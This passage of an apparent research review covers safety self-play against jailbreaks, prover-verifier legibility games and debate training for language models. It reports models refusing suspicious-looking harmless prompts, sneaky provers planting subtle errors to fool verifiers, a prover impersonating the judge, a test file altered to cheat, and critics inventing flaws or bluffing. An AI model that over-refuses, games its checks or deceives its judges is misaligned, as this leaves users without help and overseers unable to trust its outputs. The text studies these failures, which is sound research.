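If a and b are equal, the defender should refuse any prompt that is more than one-third likely to be harmful. Raising b raises this threshold, but never quite to one-half. If a strong attacker disguises its prompts so well that harmful and harmless ones look identical, h is one-half for every prompt, because half of the original requests are harmful. The defender then earns more by refusing every prompt, including the harmless ones, however large the helpfulness reward b is.

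AdvGame's judge only compares pairs of responses, so a response gets no separate bonus just for being harmless. If the judge always favors answering harmless requests and deflecting harmful ones, the threshold for answering is exactly a one-half probability that the request is harmless. This should make the defender less cautious, but it still has no reason to answer when it cannot tell harmless requests from harmful ones.

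### What happened to safety and usefulness

Liu and colleagues started from a version of Llama-3.1-8B with its safety training removed. The table compares several defenders on prompts from WildJailbreak, a dataset that includes disguised harmful requests and harmless ones that look suspicious. The last column shows how often a judge preferred each model's answers over a reference model's on ordinary requests, after adjusting for length.

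| Model | Attack success, disguised harmful prompts | Compliance, suspicious-looking harmless prompts | Chat win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 99.1% | 99.2% | 19.2% |
| Official Llama-3.1-8B | 67.5% | 98.4% | 25.1% |
| Self-play without private reasoning | 6.2% | 47.0% | 13.7% |
| Self-play with private reasoning | 53.6% | 91.8% | 10.5% |
| The same, plus ordinary chat examples | 24.0% | 80.6% | 16.3% |

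The defender trained without private reasoning was by far the safest, but it refused more than half of the suspicious-looking harmless prompts. It complied with 92.4% of the harmless prompts in XSTest, which resemble harmful requests but have not been disguised by an attacker. This fits the calculation, which predicts that refusals will be concentrated where harmful and harmless prompts are hardest to tell apart. It does not prove that the payoffs caused the refusals, since the defender with private reasoning had the same payoffs and refused far less often.

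The game rewarded the defender for answering harmless prompts but not for answering them well, much as Tava's reward left out variety. With private reasoning, the defender's chat win rate fell from 19.2% to 10.5%, and its average answer became about three-quarters shorter. Liu and colleagues recovered part of the loss by mixing in training on ordinary chat examples. This also made the defender safer, though it complied with fewer harmless prompts.

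Paulus and colleagues tested both methods on the same benchmarks. HarmBench is another collection of harmful requests, IFBench measures how well a model follows instructions, and Arena-Hard uses a language model to judge answers to difficult user requests.

| Model | Attack success, HarmBench | Attack success, WildJailbreak | Compliance, WildJailbreak | IFBench | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
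| Qwen2.5-7B, original | 31.6% | 69.6% | 100.0% | 29.4 | 55.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Self-RedTeam | 16.8% | 41.1% | 98.4% | 25.9 | 52.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, AdvGame | 4.7% | 8.5% | 94.4% | 30.7 | 61.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, original | 25.0% | 58.6% | 98.8% | 28.2 | 33.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, Self-RedTeam | 14.9% | 11.5% | 72.8% | 22.3 | 13.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, AdvGame | 7.4% | 6.4% | 69.9% | 26.4 | 41.0 |

AdvGame preserved general usefulness on both Qwen and Llama. On Qwen, it greatly improved safety with a fairly small loss of compliance, and the results show little sign that either objective crowded out the other. On Llama, despite the reward for compliance, the defender refused about 30% of the harmless WildJailbreak prompts, compared with about 1% before training. Its compliance on XSTest rose slightly, from 84.4% to 88.0%, so the new refusals were again concentrated on harmless prompts designed to look dangerous.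 A team that wants the lowest attack success might accept this, but it is a large loss for a team that regards helping with such requests as part of the primary objective.

The results do not isolate the benefit of a non-zero-sum game, because AdvGame also uses separate models for the two roles, pairwise judgements and a different learning algorithm. Some of these choices clearly matter. When Paulus and colleagues had the judge score each response on its own instead of comparing pairs, attack success on HarmBench rose from 4.7% to 14.1% and the Arena-Hard score fell from 61.3 to 56.3. Safety and usefulness both got worse, which looks more like exploitation of a faulty judge than one objective displacing the other.

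Bullwinkel and colleagues also include helpfulness in the defender's reward, but assign the two objectives to different prompts. Half the prompts are harmful, and the defender earns a reward for responding to them safely. The other half are harmless, and for these it earns a helpfulness reward, which is its relevance score multiplied by its detail score, so a long but irrelevant answer earns nothing. No response can therefore gain one reward by sacrificing the other. The objectives can still conflict, because the defender uses the same weights for every response and has to work out which kind of prompt it has received.

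The results fit this account. Training against a 7-billion-parameter attacker reduced attack success on disguised harmful prompts from 85.9% to 31.7%, while compliance with suspicious-looking harmless prompts fell from 99.2% to 95.6%. Training against a 14-billion-parameter attacker reduced attack success further, to 21.2%, but compliance fell to 88.8%. Scores for knowledge and reasoning barely changed with either attacker. The reward was the same in both cases, so the extra refusals probably came from the stronger attacker, though each result is from a single run.

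Bullwinkel and colleagues also tested reward-decoupled normalisation by replacing it with a weighted sum. Average attack success on the disguised prompts rose from 21.8% to 30.4%, but with a standard deviation of 14.9 points across three runs, the difference could be chance. If it is real, it probably comes from the attacker. The defender's responses to a given prompt all earn the same kind of reward, so there is nothing to separate within a group. The attacker earns rewards for both success and prompt quality on every attack, and these can compete.

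## Clarity rewards in prover-verifier games

In a prover-verifier game, correctness and clarity depend on the same text. Writing for a weak reader may leave the prover less room for the reasoning that leads to the right answer, but rewarding only the answer gives it no incentive to stay readable. Kirchner and colleagues tried three ways of combining the two rewards, and the one that put correctness strictly first did not work best.

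### What training for correctness alone does to readers

Kirchner and colleagues rewarded one prover only for correct answers. It began solving each problem in several ways, which made its solutions longer. After about 8,000 training steps, the solutions hit the maximum length and accuracy dropped sharply.

To measure the effect on readers, the researchers gave people 45 seconds to judge whether a whole solution was valid, without scratch paper or a calculator. They collected 15,983 judgements from 75 people and dropped four participants who did no better than chance. People could reliably tell correct from incorrect solutions by the starting model, but were slower and less accurate on solutions by the trained model. OpenAI's summary of the work, *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024), reports nearly twice as many errors. The decline was largest on questions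 the model could not reliably solve, where checking matters most.

The choice of problems could account for part of this decline. The researchers left out problems on which a prover's 128 attempts were all correct or all wrong, about a third of the total. The remaining problems may be harder when the prover is more accurate, and people would then judge its solutions less accurately even if the writing were equally clear. But the helpful provers in the game also became more accurate over time, and people got better at judging their solutions.

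Newer models show a weaker version of the same pattern. Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026), in *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, collected 84,396 reasoning texts from 12 open models. They showed two small models longer and longer openings of each text and recorded how often the small models then reached the right answer. The 12 models' accuracy correlated at −0.39 with this measure. GPT-OSS-120B was the most accurate, at 81%, but came 11th out of 12 for usefulness to the small models. Kimi-K2-Thinking and DeepSeek-R1, which were next in accuracy after the two GPT-OSS models, came first and third.

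The 12 models also differ in size, data and training method, so the correlation does not show that rewarding correctness made their reasoning harder to use. The measure covers only reasoning that led to a correct answer, so it doesn't directly test whether a small model would notice a mistake. However, Roytburg and colleagues found that it partly predicts how well weak models check mathematical and logical reasoning.

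### Completeness, soundness and the order of rewards

Kirchner and colleagues state completeness and soundness as strict conditions on a verifier score between 0 and 1. On every problem, the helpful prover's solution must be correct and score 1 (completeness), and any incorrect solution from a prover of the same model family must score 0 (soundness). Soundness covers only that family because, in practice, one needs to know whether to trust a system of a known size and design. Real networks will not meet either condition perfectly, so the researchers looked for a helpful prover that is usually right and usually accepted, and a verifier that withstands a limited set of attacks.

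In symbols, the theoretical reward is a function r(v, q), where v is the verifier's score and q is 1 if the solution fits the prover's role and 0 if it does not. Its two conditions are

r(v₁, 1) > r(v₂, 0) for all scores v₁ and v₂

r(v₁, 1) > r(v₂, 1) whenever v₁ > v₂

Kirchner and colleagues prove from these conditions that the game's equilibria are exactly the cases in which completeness and soundness hold. These are Stackelberg equilibria, in which the verifier commits to a strategy first and the provers then give their best responses. If the helpful prover got a problem wrong, the first line implies that it could gain by switching to a correct solution. If the verifier gave any credit to an incorrect solution, the second line implies that the sneaky prover could gain by switching to that solution, and the verifier would then be making an error that a better strategy would avoid.

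The proof assumes that a prover can be any function from problems to solutions, but no trained model can represent every such function. Hammond and Adam-Day (2024), in *Neural Interactive Proofs*, class the experiment with the protocol Anil and colleagues introduced in 2021, in which the prover sends one message and the verifier decides. They prove that, for some problems, being at equilibrium in that protocol is neither necessary nor sufficient for a prover and verifier to form a valid proof system. Their version has a single prover and no sneaky role, so the result does not contradict the theorem of Kirchner and colleagues, but it suggests that the theorem's guarantee depends heavily on the details of the game. A single message also limits what a verifier can check. In theory, a verifier that can ask follow-up questions can handle a class of problems believed to be much larger.

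### The training rounds

The provers and verifiers came from the GPT-4 family, and in the main experiment the prover had used about 1,000 times as much computing power in pretraining as the verifier. Kirchner and colleagues added 100,000 synthetic problems to a standard set of grade-school problems, then split the combined set in half so that the prover and verifier never trained on the same problem.

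The two phases of each round worked as follows:

1. The verifier learned from pairs of solutions to the same problem, one correct and one incorrect, by raising the score of the correct one relative to the other. A small extra term kept its scores centred on zero. Its data contained equal numbers of correct and incorrect solutions.
2. The prover received a role at random for each problem and learned to raise its reward from the new verifier, with a small penalty for drifting from the starting model. In the main run, this phase ended when the sneaky prover's incorrect solutions scored as high as the helpful prover's correct ones.

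The prover and verifier both restarted from their original weights every round. Only the verifier's training data carried over, so a trick that worked in one round became an example of what to reject in the next.

### Three rewards for the prover

In practice the verifier's score V(z) can be any number, positive or negative. Let u be that score minus the average score for the same problem and role. Kirchner and colleagues tested these rewards:

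**Signed relative convincingness**

R = u if u > 0 and the solution fits the role

R = −u if u > 0 and it does not fit

R = −1 if u ≤ 0

**Correctness-gated convincingness**

R = V(z) if the solution fits the role

R = −2 if it does not

**Verifier score alone**

R = V(z)

The gated reward follows the theory most closely. It meets both conditions as long as no solution scores below −2, which was true in practice. The signed reward deliberately breaks the first condition by putting convincingness ahead of the role when a solution is below average, because the researchers found that this helped training converge. The verifier score alone has no separate term for correctness, so it reflects correctness only through the verifier's training.

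This constructed example shows what a helpful prover would earn for four solutions whose scores average zero.

| Solution | Verifier score | Signed | Gated | Verifier alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, convincing | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Incorrect, fairly convincing | 0.5 | −0.5 | −2 | 0.5 |
| Correct, unconvincing | −0.5 | −1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Incorrect, unconvincing | −1.5 | −1 | −2 | −1.5 |

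The signed reward ranks a fairly convincing wrong answer above a correct one that the verifier finds unconvincing. By itself, this seems to encourage clarity to crowd out correctness.

The signed reward also has a property that works the other way. Suppose the helpful prover's answer has a probability p of being correct, and its presentation earns an above-average score u. The signed reward is then on average

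pu − (1 − p)u = (2p − 1)u

so making the solution more convincing pays only if the answer is more likely to be right than wrong. The gated reward averages pV − 2(1 − p), which rises with V whenever p is above zero. It puts correctness first, yet it encourages the prover to present a doubtful answer as persuasively as a reliable one. If the aim is for convincingness to be a sign of correctness, the signed reward has the better incentive once solutions are above average.

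### Results with the signed reward

The signed reward gave the best training dynamics. Within each round, both roles steadily raised their verifier scores. The helpful prover's accuracy rose for most of the round and then fell towards the end, possibly because the two roles share weights and the sneaky role was learning to give wrong answers. Over successive rounds, the sneaky prover needed more training steps to produce incorrect solutions that the verifier scored highly.

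Shared weights could also have slowed the sneaky prover, making the verifier look stronger than it was. Kirchner and colleagues checked this by training separate attackers that played only the sneaky role, using each of the three rewards in turn. The attackers generally took longer to succeed against verifiers from later rounds. When the verifier had one-hundredth of the prover's pretraining compute, no attacker beat it within 8,000 steps after the initial round. A verifier with one-thousandth of the compute remained beatable until round 4. The researchers acknowledge that these attackers cover only a small sample of what an adversary could try.

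Training depended heavily on the verifier's size. The dynamics were similar for verifiers with between about 1/1,000 and 1/60 of the prover's compute, but training became unstable at 1/10,000. One prover trained against such a small verifier wrote a long preamble, repeatedly saying it would define useful notation, and then gave a man's age in dollars. When the verifier was as large as the prover, the prover's solutions were accurate but hard to read, and the verifier did not become more robust. Poor tuning may explain both failures, but the researchers suspect that a very weak verifier cannot check the work, and that a prover can more easily predict the mistakes of a verifier like itself. A clarity reward from a model is therefore useful only if the model is a suitable stand-in for the intended reader.

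The sneaky prover's errors also became harder to find. GPT-4 rated short portions of its solutions, and over the rounds the average rating rose while the lowest rating in each solution stayed very low. The solutions became mostly sound, with one bad step. One late solution about painting an apartment gives 1,150 ÷ 400 as 3.25 instead of 2.875. The solution therefore uses four gallons of paint when three would be enough, but everything else in it follows correctly.

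Although the reward used no human judgements, people in the 45-second test judged the helpful prover's solutions more accurately and quickly as the rounds went on. By the end, they did as well as they had on the starting model's solutions, while the prover had become much more accurate.

The evidence about the sneaky prover is weaker. People's accuracy on its solutions fell over the rounds, but this result comes from a pilot study of ten people who had a minute per solution. They saw the rounds in order over a month, so practice could have hidden part of the decline, or fatigue could have produced it.

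### Why the gated reward did worse

With the gated reward, the verifier did not become steadily harder to fool. The sneaky prover needed fewer steps to succeed in round 3 than in round 1, and the number began to rise only from round 5. In each round, the sneaky prover's accuracy fell quickly, as intended, but its solutions became convincing more slowly than under the signed reward.

Kirchner and colleagues think the two roles settled into different styles. They trained a very small classifier to tell which role had written a solution and scored it on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. With the signed reward, its score reached nearly 1 by the end of the first round but stayed close to 0.5 throughout the last round. With the gated reward, the roles remained easy to tell apart throughout training.

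If the helpful and sneaky roles write in different styles, the verifier's training data lets it use style as a proxy for correctness. Most correct solutions in the data come from the helpful role and most incorrect ones from the sneaky role. Suppose both shares are 95%. A verifier that recognises only the style of each role will then label 95% of the solutions correctly without checking any arithmetic. It will be little use against the next sneaky prover, which can fool it just by writing in a different style.

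This would also explain why the signed reward succeeded. A below-average verifier score lowers the prover's reward by the same amount in either role, whether or not the answer is correct, so both roles have a strong incentive to write in whatever style the verifier currently scores highly. Under the gated reward, the sneaky prover gets most of its gain just for giving a wrong answer, and it can do that in a different style.

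As designed, the gated reward always put fitting the role first for each individual solution. But the game is also meant to produce a verifier that can tell correct solutions from incorrect ones, and that depends on the kinds of mistakes the sneaky prover supplies. Giving the role strict priority in the prover's reward therefore does not guarantee that training prioritizes the goal of the whole game.

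The comparison is only suggestive. The researchers tuned the mix of old and new solutions in the verifier's data for the signed reward and reused it for the gated one. They say better settings or more rounds might have helped. The two rewards also differ in more than their priorities. The signed reward subtracts the average score and penalises a convincing misfit in proportion to its score, and either difference might have improved training. Because the training dynamics were poor, the researchers did not test the gated provers' solutions on people, so the effect on human readers is unknown.

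It might be possible to keep the gate and rebalance the data. The researchers balanced correct and incorrect solutions across both roles combined. Balancing them within each role would stop style from predicting correctness, though a well-trained helpful prover produces few incorrect solutions to sample, and a well-trained sneaky prover produces few correct ones.

### Rewarding the verifier's score alone

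Kirchner and colleagues trained a prover with no assigned role, using the verifier's score as its only reward. In each round, they trained it until its accuracy fell below 20%, by which time it was exploiting the verifier's errors. They then added its correct and incorrect solutions to the next verifier's data, deliberately using reward hacking to find the verifier's weaknesses.

It made the verifiers somewhat sounder. In later rounds the prover generally took longer to collapse, and mid-sized verifiers improved the most. But when the researchers attacked these verifiers using the signed and gated rewards, robustness rose over the rounds in only some cases.

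Human readers showed no significant improvement over three rounds. This result also comes from the flawed pilot, so fatigue might have hidden a real gain.

### How large the legibility tax is

*Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* puts the helpful prover's accuracy at 60%, compared with 80% for the prover trained on correctness alone, so the legibility tax is about 20 percentage points. OpenAI describes the helpful prover as keeping half of the improvement from correctness training, which would mean the starting model's accuracy was roughly 40%.

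A loss of this size would meet the test for crowding out if accuracy were the only measure. But the baseline had neither a clarity reward nor a sneaky role, so the whole loss can't be attributed to the clarity reward. The end-of-round decline suggests that learning to give wrong answers in the sneaky role made the prover less accurate in the helpful one. Training a helpful prover with its own weights would show how much of the loss comes from this.

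Another possible cause is that the prover had to reason and explain in the same text. The baseline could work through a problem several times before answering, while the helpful prover had to make every line of its working acceptable to a small model. Kirchner and colleagues say that their estimate may therefore be too pessimistic, and that one model could find the answer before another explains it. The decoupled prover-verifier game uses this idea. Kirchner and colleagues also note that they could have stopped the correctness-only run earlier, when its solutions were less accurate but more readable, though they knew of no principled way to choose when to stop.

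These figures all come from one set of fairly easy problems with standardised solutions, and the starting model had already seen some of the training problems. The method also needs known answers. It is hard to predict from these results how large the tax would be in research mathematics or programming, where a readable solution may need to be much longer than a correct one.

A partial replication in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* found a larger tax. It used Llama-2-7b-chat as the prover and Qwen2-1.5B as the verifier on a similar set of grade-school problems. Accuracy was 9.6% before training, 57.0% after training on correctness alone and 22.3% after the game. The gain after the game was only about a quarter of the gain from training on correctness alone. The helpful prover's accuracy again began to fall partway through a round.

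The replication changed several parts of the method. It gave the sneaky prover the correct answer, so that the prover could avoid that answer without first solving the problem, and it divided the verifier's scores by their standard deviation as well as centring them. The verifier had about a fifth as many parameters as the prover, a far smaller gap than in the original experiment. Training stopped in round 4, when the sneaky prover could no longer match the helpful one's scores. The paper reports no tests with people, so it confirms the loss of accuracy but does not show what readers gained in return. It also suggests that a lack of private reasoning before the explanation may have been another main cause of the tax.

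Rewarding some forms of readability reduces performance far less. In *DeepSeek-R1*, the reward for keeping to one language only slightly reduced coding performance. A model can keep to one language without changing how it solves the problem, whereas satisfying a weak verifier may rule out whole lines of reasoning.

### Gating without a sneaky prover

A more recent experiment shows that gating can work well in an adversarial game with different players. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Right in the Right Way*, trained a generator against a discriminator, a second model that learns to tell the generator's outputs from a set of demonstrations, which people wrote for most of the tasks. The generator's reward is

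R = (1 if the output passes an automatic check, otherwise 0) × D

where D is the discriminator's estimate of the probability that the output is a demonstration.

In bug fixing, training on the tests plus a reward for human-like style raised accuracy from 50% to 65% and kept the edits about as small as those of human programmers. Training on the tests alone gave similar accuracy, but the model tended to rewrite the program from scratch, despite instructions not to. The style reward therefore reduced accuracy little or not at all here.

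No player in this game is rewarded for being wrong, which probably explains why gating did not cause the problem that Kirchner and colleagues saw. Their verifier was supposed to learn correctness but could rely on style instead, whereas the discriminator here is supposed to learn style. The discriminator can also be trained only on outputs that passed the check, so that it cannot use failure to tell outputs apart.

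Damani and colleagues also compared the product with a plain sum of the two rewards. The choice made little difference in bug fixing, where small edits tend to satisfy both, but a large difference in an arithmetic task where the model could pass a deliberately flawed automatic check by altering the test file. With the sum, a solution that cheated still earned the full reward for passing, whereas with the product its reward fell towards zero once the discriminator had learned to recognise cheating. True accuracy rose from 20% to 60%, and the model cheated about 1% of the time. A model trained on the flawed check alone, after first learning from the demonstrations, cheated more than 96% of the time, even with a penalty for drifting from the model it started from.

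In that task, the auxiliary reward protected the primary objective from a faulty measure of it. This worked because most of the demonstrations were honest, although 10% cheated. A discriminator trained on demonstrations with more cheating would have been less likely to penalize it.

The discriminator can still learn the wrong thing. When Damani and colleagues trained a generator to write stories and let the discriminator read them in full, the discriminator relied heavily on length, and the stories swung between long and short during training. Giving the discriminator a short description of each story's plot, style and tone made training more stable and raised the stories' quality scores.

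## Persuasion, length and format rewards in debate training

In a prover-verifier game, researchers can reweight or remove the reward for clarity. Debate has no separate clarity reward, but style still affects the reward because the judge prefers some styles to others. Designers want correct answers, but training rewards favourable verdicts, which depend on correctness and on anything else that sways the judge, such as length, confident wording or bold type.

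Suppose a judge accepts a wrong, badly presented solution 30% of the time, correctness adds 40 percentage points to that rate, and perfect style adds 30. The reward is then a weighted sum in which style counts three-quarters as much as correctness. Nobody chose these weights, and because every available judge prefers some styles to others, researchers can't set the weight on style to zero to run the usual comparison without the auxiliary reward. The closest substitute is a training run that rewards the true answer.

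Policies can quickly learn to exploit a judge's biases. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on unreliable graders, describes an experiment in which researchers planted eight biases in a judge. Policies learned to exploit six of them after 68 to 478 training steps, and took longer to exploit those less closely tied to the task.

Debate is supposed to counter this by giving the judge an opponent's objections. But the opponent also earns its reward from the verdict, so it has the same incentive to learn what the judge likes.

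### The rewards in DeepMind's experiment

Kenton and colleagues trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model on problems similar to those in the American Invitational Mathematics Examination. Their judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which solves about 66% of the problems on its own. The trained model started slightly below that level and soon passed it.

Alice's solution earns r, the share of the judge's votes that she wins, and Bob's critique earns 1 − r. The training also penalizes long critiques and badly formatted reasoning. If Alice's solution lacks a final answer in the required box, a fixed negative reward replaces her total. In the variant where Alice writes a rebuttal, it has a word limit like Bob's critique, but her solution has no limit.

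The contest pays between 0 and 1, so the −1 for badly formatted reasoning is worse than losing every vote, and no amount of persuasion can make up for it. The word penalty, by contrast, can be worth paying. If Bob writes n words under a limit of L and loses k for each extra word, his reward is

(1 − r) − k · max(0, n − L)

Going over the word limit raises Bob's reward only if it increases his share of the votes by more than the length penalty. With k at 0.01, for example, he can never gain by going more than 100 words over. If he would already win 90% of the votes at the limit, he has at most 0.1 left to gain, so even ten extra words would not be worthwhile.

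### Peak accuracy and what came after it

Kenton and colleagues compared debate with two single-player setups. In one, the judge read Alice's solution without a critique. In the other, Alice earned a reward for matching the correct answer, which gives a rough ceiling for the other methods.

| Source of Alice's reward | Training runs | Peak accuracy on held-out problems |
|---|---|---|
| Judge, no critic | 3 | 72.6% |
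| Judge, after a debate | 4 | 74.7% |
| Correct answers | 1 | 77.3% |

Debate closed about 45% of the gap between the other two. The researchers estimate a 99.87% probability that debate has the higher peak, but acknowledge that this is overconfident because it treats several attempts at the same problem as independent. To locate each peak, they also needed the correct answers, which a team relying on a judge would not have.

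Kenton and colleagues therefore put more weight on what happened afterwards. Without a critic, accuracy fell while reward kept rising, but with a critic, accuracy levelled off near its peak and the judge's verdicts stayed correlated with the truth for much longer.

The single-player Alice learned to insert comments that impersonated the judge or an approving Bob. These comments appeared in about 90% of her solutions by 30% of the way through training and in almost all of them by 60%. The judge accepted one solution that gave a wrong answer of 128 to a counting problem and included text saying that Bob "can't find flaws" and predicting an easy win. Over the run, the judge's responses shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

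These habits did not appear in the debates, although Alice still took shortcuts and occasionally declared a problem flawed. Part of the difference may come from slower training. The researchers cut the learning rate to a quarter to keep the two-player game stable, and only about half of each batch trained Alice. Both changes would delay hacking even if the critic had no effect. A single-player run at the same lower learning rate would show how much of the delay they explain. It is less clear that they explain the higher peak.

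### What the word limit prevented

Kenton and colleagues report in their summary of the work that accuracy collapsed during training in the early debates without a word limit, which Bob nearly always won by being verbose.

A simple calculation shows why Bob's success would damage Alice's accuracy. Let a be the probability that the judge accepts a correct solution, and b the probability that it accepts a wrong one. If Alice's solution has a probability p of being correct, she can expect

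pa + (1 − p)b = b + p(a − b)

Training therefore rewards greater accuracy only in proportion to the gap between a and b. Alice's tricks push both probabilities towards 1 in single-player training, and Bob's push both towards 0 when he dominates. In either case the gap closes, and training stops rewarding correct answers.

The word limit maintained this gap by discouraging long critiques, but Bob still had other tricks. With a limit of 150 words, he turned to bold text and emphatic language and occasionally dominated the game, though Alice's accuracy remained stable. Kenton and colleagues describe critiques in capital letters that insist the solution has a catastrophic, irrefutable flaw. They attribute Bob's advantage partly to the order of play, since he can adapt his critique to Alice's solution, while she has to prepare for any critique.

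The judge's prompt already included an instruction to ignore persuasive language and a warning that Bob would look for flaws even in correct solutions, but evidently this was not enough.

Kenton and colleagues give no figures for the runs without a word limit, so how much the limit helped is uncertain. How much it weakened Bob's explanations is also uncertain, because runs with limits of 50, 100 and 150 words had similar training dynamics and peak accuracy.

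Competition mathematics may be an easy case, because a few sentences are often enough to explain a decisive error. In one debate with a 100-word limit, Alice assumed that a variable could reach its lower bound. Bob pointed out that an equation needing three positive roots would then have only one real root, and the judge agreed.

Other tasks may need a looser length limit. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, studied debates about code and abstract puzzles without training the players. In 95% to 100% of reviews with the right verdict, the critic had worked through the problem again and shown its work. When critics wrongly endorsed a proposal, they had usually accepted its framing instead of checking it. Under a tight length limit, a critic can still check proposals in private but may not be able to show the judge enough of its work.

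### Instructions against incentives

Most versions of Bob's prompt called him an "Honest Broker" and told him that if Alice was wrong, he should explain the one error that changed the answer, and if she was right, he should confirm the solution. He often conceded early in training, but by late training he rarely did, and he behaved like a Bob whose prompt asked only for the strongest evidence against Alice.

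Bob's reward explains this. If he confirms a correct solution and the judge believes him, r is close to 1 and he earns almost nothing. If he raises an objection that wins just one vote in eight, he earns 0.125. Bob learned to point out steps that Alice had skipped, but also to quibble about wording, such as whether a problem referred to real or complex numbers. The quibbles seldom won a majority of the votes, but he was rewarded even for a minority.

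The reward also overrode bad instructions. In some runs, Kenton and colleagues told Alice to give a convincing wrong answer. Her accuracy started much lower, but training raised it to a similar peak because solving the problem was an easier way to win. With a weakened judge, however, a Bob told to mislead kept inventing errors throughout training, because the inventions worked on that judge and the reward didn't discourage them.

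### Step-by-step formatting

In a separate single-player test, the researchers required Alice to write her solution as numbered steps, each with a character limit, and penalised violations. They expected small steps to be easier for the judge to check, but accuracy peaked lower than in the ordinary single-player run and later fell faster.

Kenton and colleagues suspect that the format diverted some of the model's capacity from mathematics, but they did not analyse the solutions in detail. Short steps may also have left no room for reasoning that Alice needed, which is one suspected cause of the legibility tax in prover-verifier games. The faster decline suggests that neatly numbered steps might also make a wrong solution more convincing. The researchers tried this format only without a critic, so the result does not show what the format would do in a debate.

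The penalties for an invalid reasoning section or a missing answer box are much less demanding, but every run included them, so we can only assume they are harmless.

### Harsh critiques and better proposals

Kenton and colleagues contrast their results with those of a concurrent study by Wells, Velja and colleagues (2026), published as a progress report on the forum LessWrong. Its debaters were copies of Qwen3-30B-A3B Instruct, and its main judge was the much weaker Llama 3.1 8B. One debater proposed a solution to a competition mathematics problem and the other criticised it. In a longer version, the proposer replied to the criticism and the critic then gave a final response.

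Proposal accuracy rose in every run. With the Llama judge, both forms of debate ended with accuracy between that of a proposer that faced the judge alone and that of a proposer trained on the correct answers.

Meanwhile, in the longer debates, the judge's agreement with the truth fell sharply after the first 50 training steps, mainly because it rejected more correct proposals. The critic had learned to condemn every proposal in strong, emotive language, whatever its quality. In the longer debates, it first agreed that the proposal looked correct, then attacked it in the final turn, when the proposer could no longer respond. A stronger judge, which was the same model as the debaters, declined similarly but more slowly.

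Accuracy can rise while the judge is failing, as long as the judge still accepts correct proposals more often than wrong ones. In this constructed example, 80% of proposals are correct.

| | Accepts correct proposals | Accepts wrong proposals | Gap | Verdicts that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the critic learns to exaggerate | 80% | 30% | 50 points | 78% |
| Afterwards | 30% | 10% | 20 points | 42% |

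The judge is now wrong more often than right, but a correct proposal still earns three times as much as a wrong one, so the proposer can still learn, though from a weaker signal. If the critic pushed the acceptance rates for both correct and wrong proposals to zero, the signal would disappear, which is probably what happened in DeepMind's runs without a word limit.

There are reasons to be cautious about the increase in accuracy. Wells and colleagues ran each setup only once and put more effort into the debate prompts than into those for the lone proposer. Kenton and colleagues also argue that the problems were too easy for the model, which led Wells and colleagues to weaken it by limiting its reasoning to 768 tokens. Some of the improvement may therefore come from the model learning to work within that limit.

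Wells and colleagues blame the rules of the game for the spurious critiques. The critic always gains by persuading the judge that the proposal is wrong, never gains by being honest, and speaks last. They suggest two changes:

- Charge the critic a large penalty if the proposer can show that a critique is spurious.
- Have both players submit their final statements at the same time, so that neither can exploit the last word.

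Someone would have to decide whether a critique is spurious for the penalty to work. If the same judge decides, the proposer gains a reason to call every critique spurious, and the players can argue about that too. Simultaneous statements avoid this problem but leave the critic's basic incentive unchanged. Wells and colleagues themselves question whether such patches would produce a robust game or only expose subtler failures.

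Kenton and colleagues weakened their judge by switching off its private reasoning and limiting its response to fewer than 50 words. With this judge, Bob often made up quotations from Alice's solution. Giving Alice a rebuttal, and so the last word, made the verdicts more reliable and improved her accuracy, but her rebuttals also filled up with bold type, capitals and accusations against Bob. With the standard judge, the extra turn gave no advantage.

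Both teams point out that a developer would normally use only the proposer's first answer, so a dishonest critic may be tolerable if it leads to better proposals. Kenton and colleagues compare Bob, the critic, to a defence attorney who argues as strongly as possible regardless of guilt. This comparison is less reassuring when Bob shares weights with Alice, the proposer, because people will later use the same network that learned to bluff as Bob. It is not yet known whether the bluffing carries over to Alice's answers.

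### Persuasion as the training objective

Some researchers have argued that persuasion is a better objective than truth in some respects. *Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization* (Reedi, Gaven et al., 2025) compared the two objectives in debates about short stories. Both debaters had read the story and argued for opposite answers to a question about it. The judge saw only the debate.

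The researchers improved the model's prompts without changing its weights. They started with 35 prompts in seven families, including logic, authority, emotional appeal and deception. After each tournament, they dropped the lower-ranked half of each family and had a language model write variations on the rest. One version of the tournament ranked prompts by how often they won, and the other ranked pairs of prompts by how often they helped the judge reach the right answer.

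In 83% of the conditions, selecting for persuasion produced a smaller gap between training and test accuracy than selecting for truth did, by up to 13.94%. Test accuracy was often as high or higher. The main exception was a 32-billion-parameter model with 100 training questions, where selecting for truth had a slight advantage.

The two versions differ in how they score prompts as well as in their goal. One makes prompts compete individually, while the other scores them in cooperating pairs, which makes it harder to tell which prompt in a pair deserves the credit. Many of the conditions also used only three, five or ten training questions, so selection for truth had very little data to work with. The result may therefore reflect competition or the tiny datasets as much as persuasion.

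A small gap between training and test results is also ambiguous. Kenton and colleagues found that the gap in reward was smaller when the reward came from a judge than when it was based on the correct answer. Their explanation is that a judge's weaknesses are much the same on every problem, whereas mathematical skills are more specific, so a trick that works on the judge transfers very well to new problems. Reedi and colleagues have better evidence than the gap alone, because they also measured how often the judge reached the right answer. But in the example run they describe, deceptive prompts overtook logical ones in the last two of 20 rounds, and they advise against optimising for persuasion alone. They also limited every argument to 150 words because the judge favoured length, so their case for persuasion comes from debates that had already ruled out one of the easiest tricks.

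Having an opponent seems to affect how a model learns to persuade. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) updated the models' weights and compared debaters with "consultants" who argued alone. As the debaters improved, they used more evidence from the text. The consultants repeated themselves more and picked up arguments that convinced the training judge but not other models. However, explicit refutation did not yet seem to influence the verdicts, so the benefit may have come simply from the judge seeing both sides.

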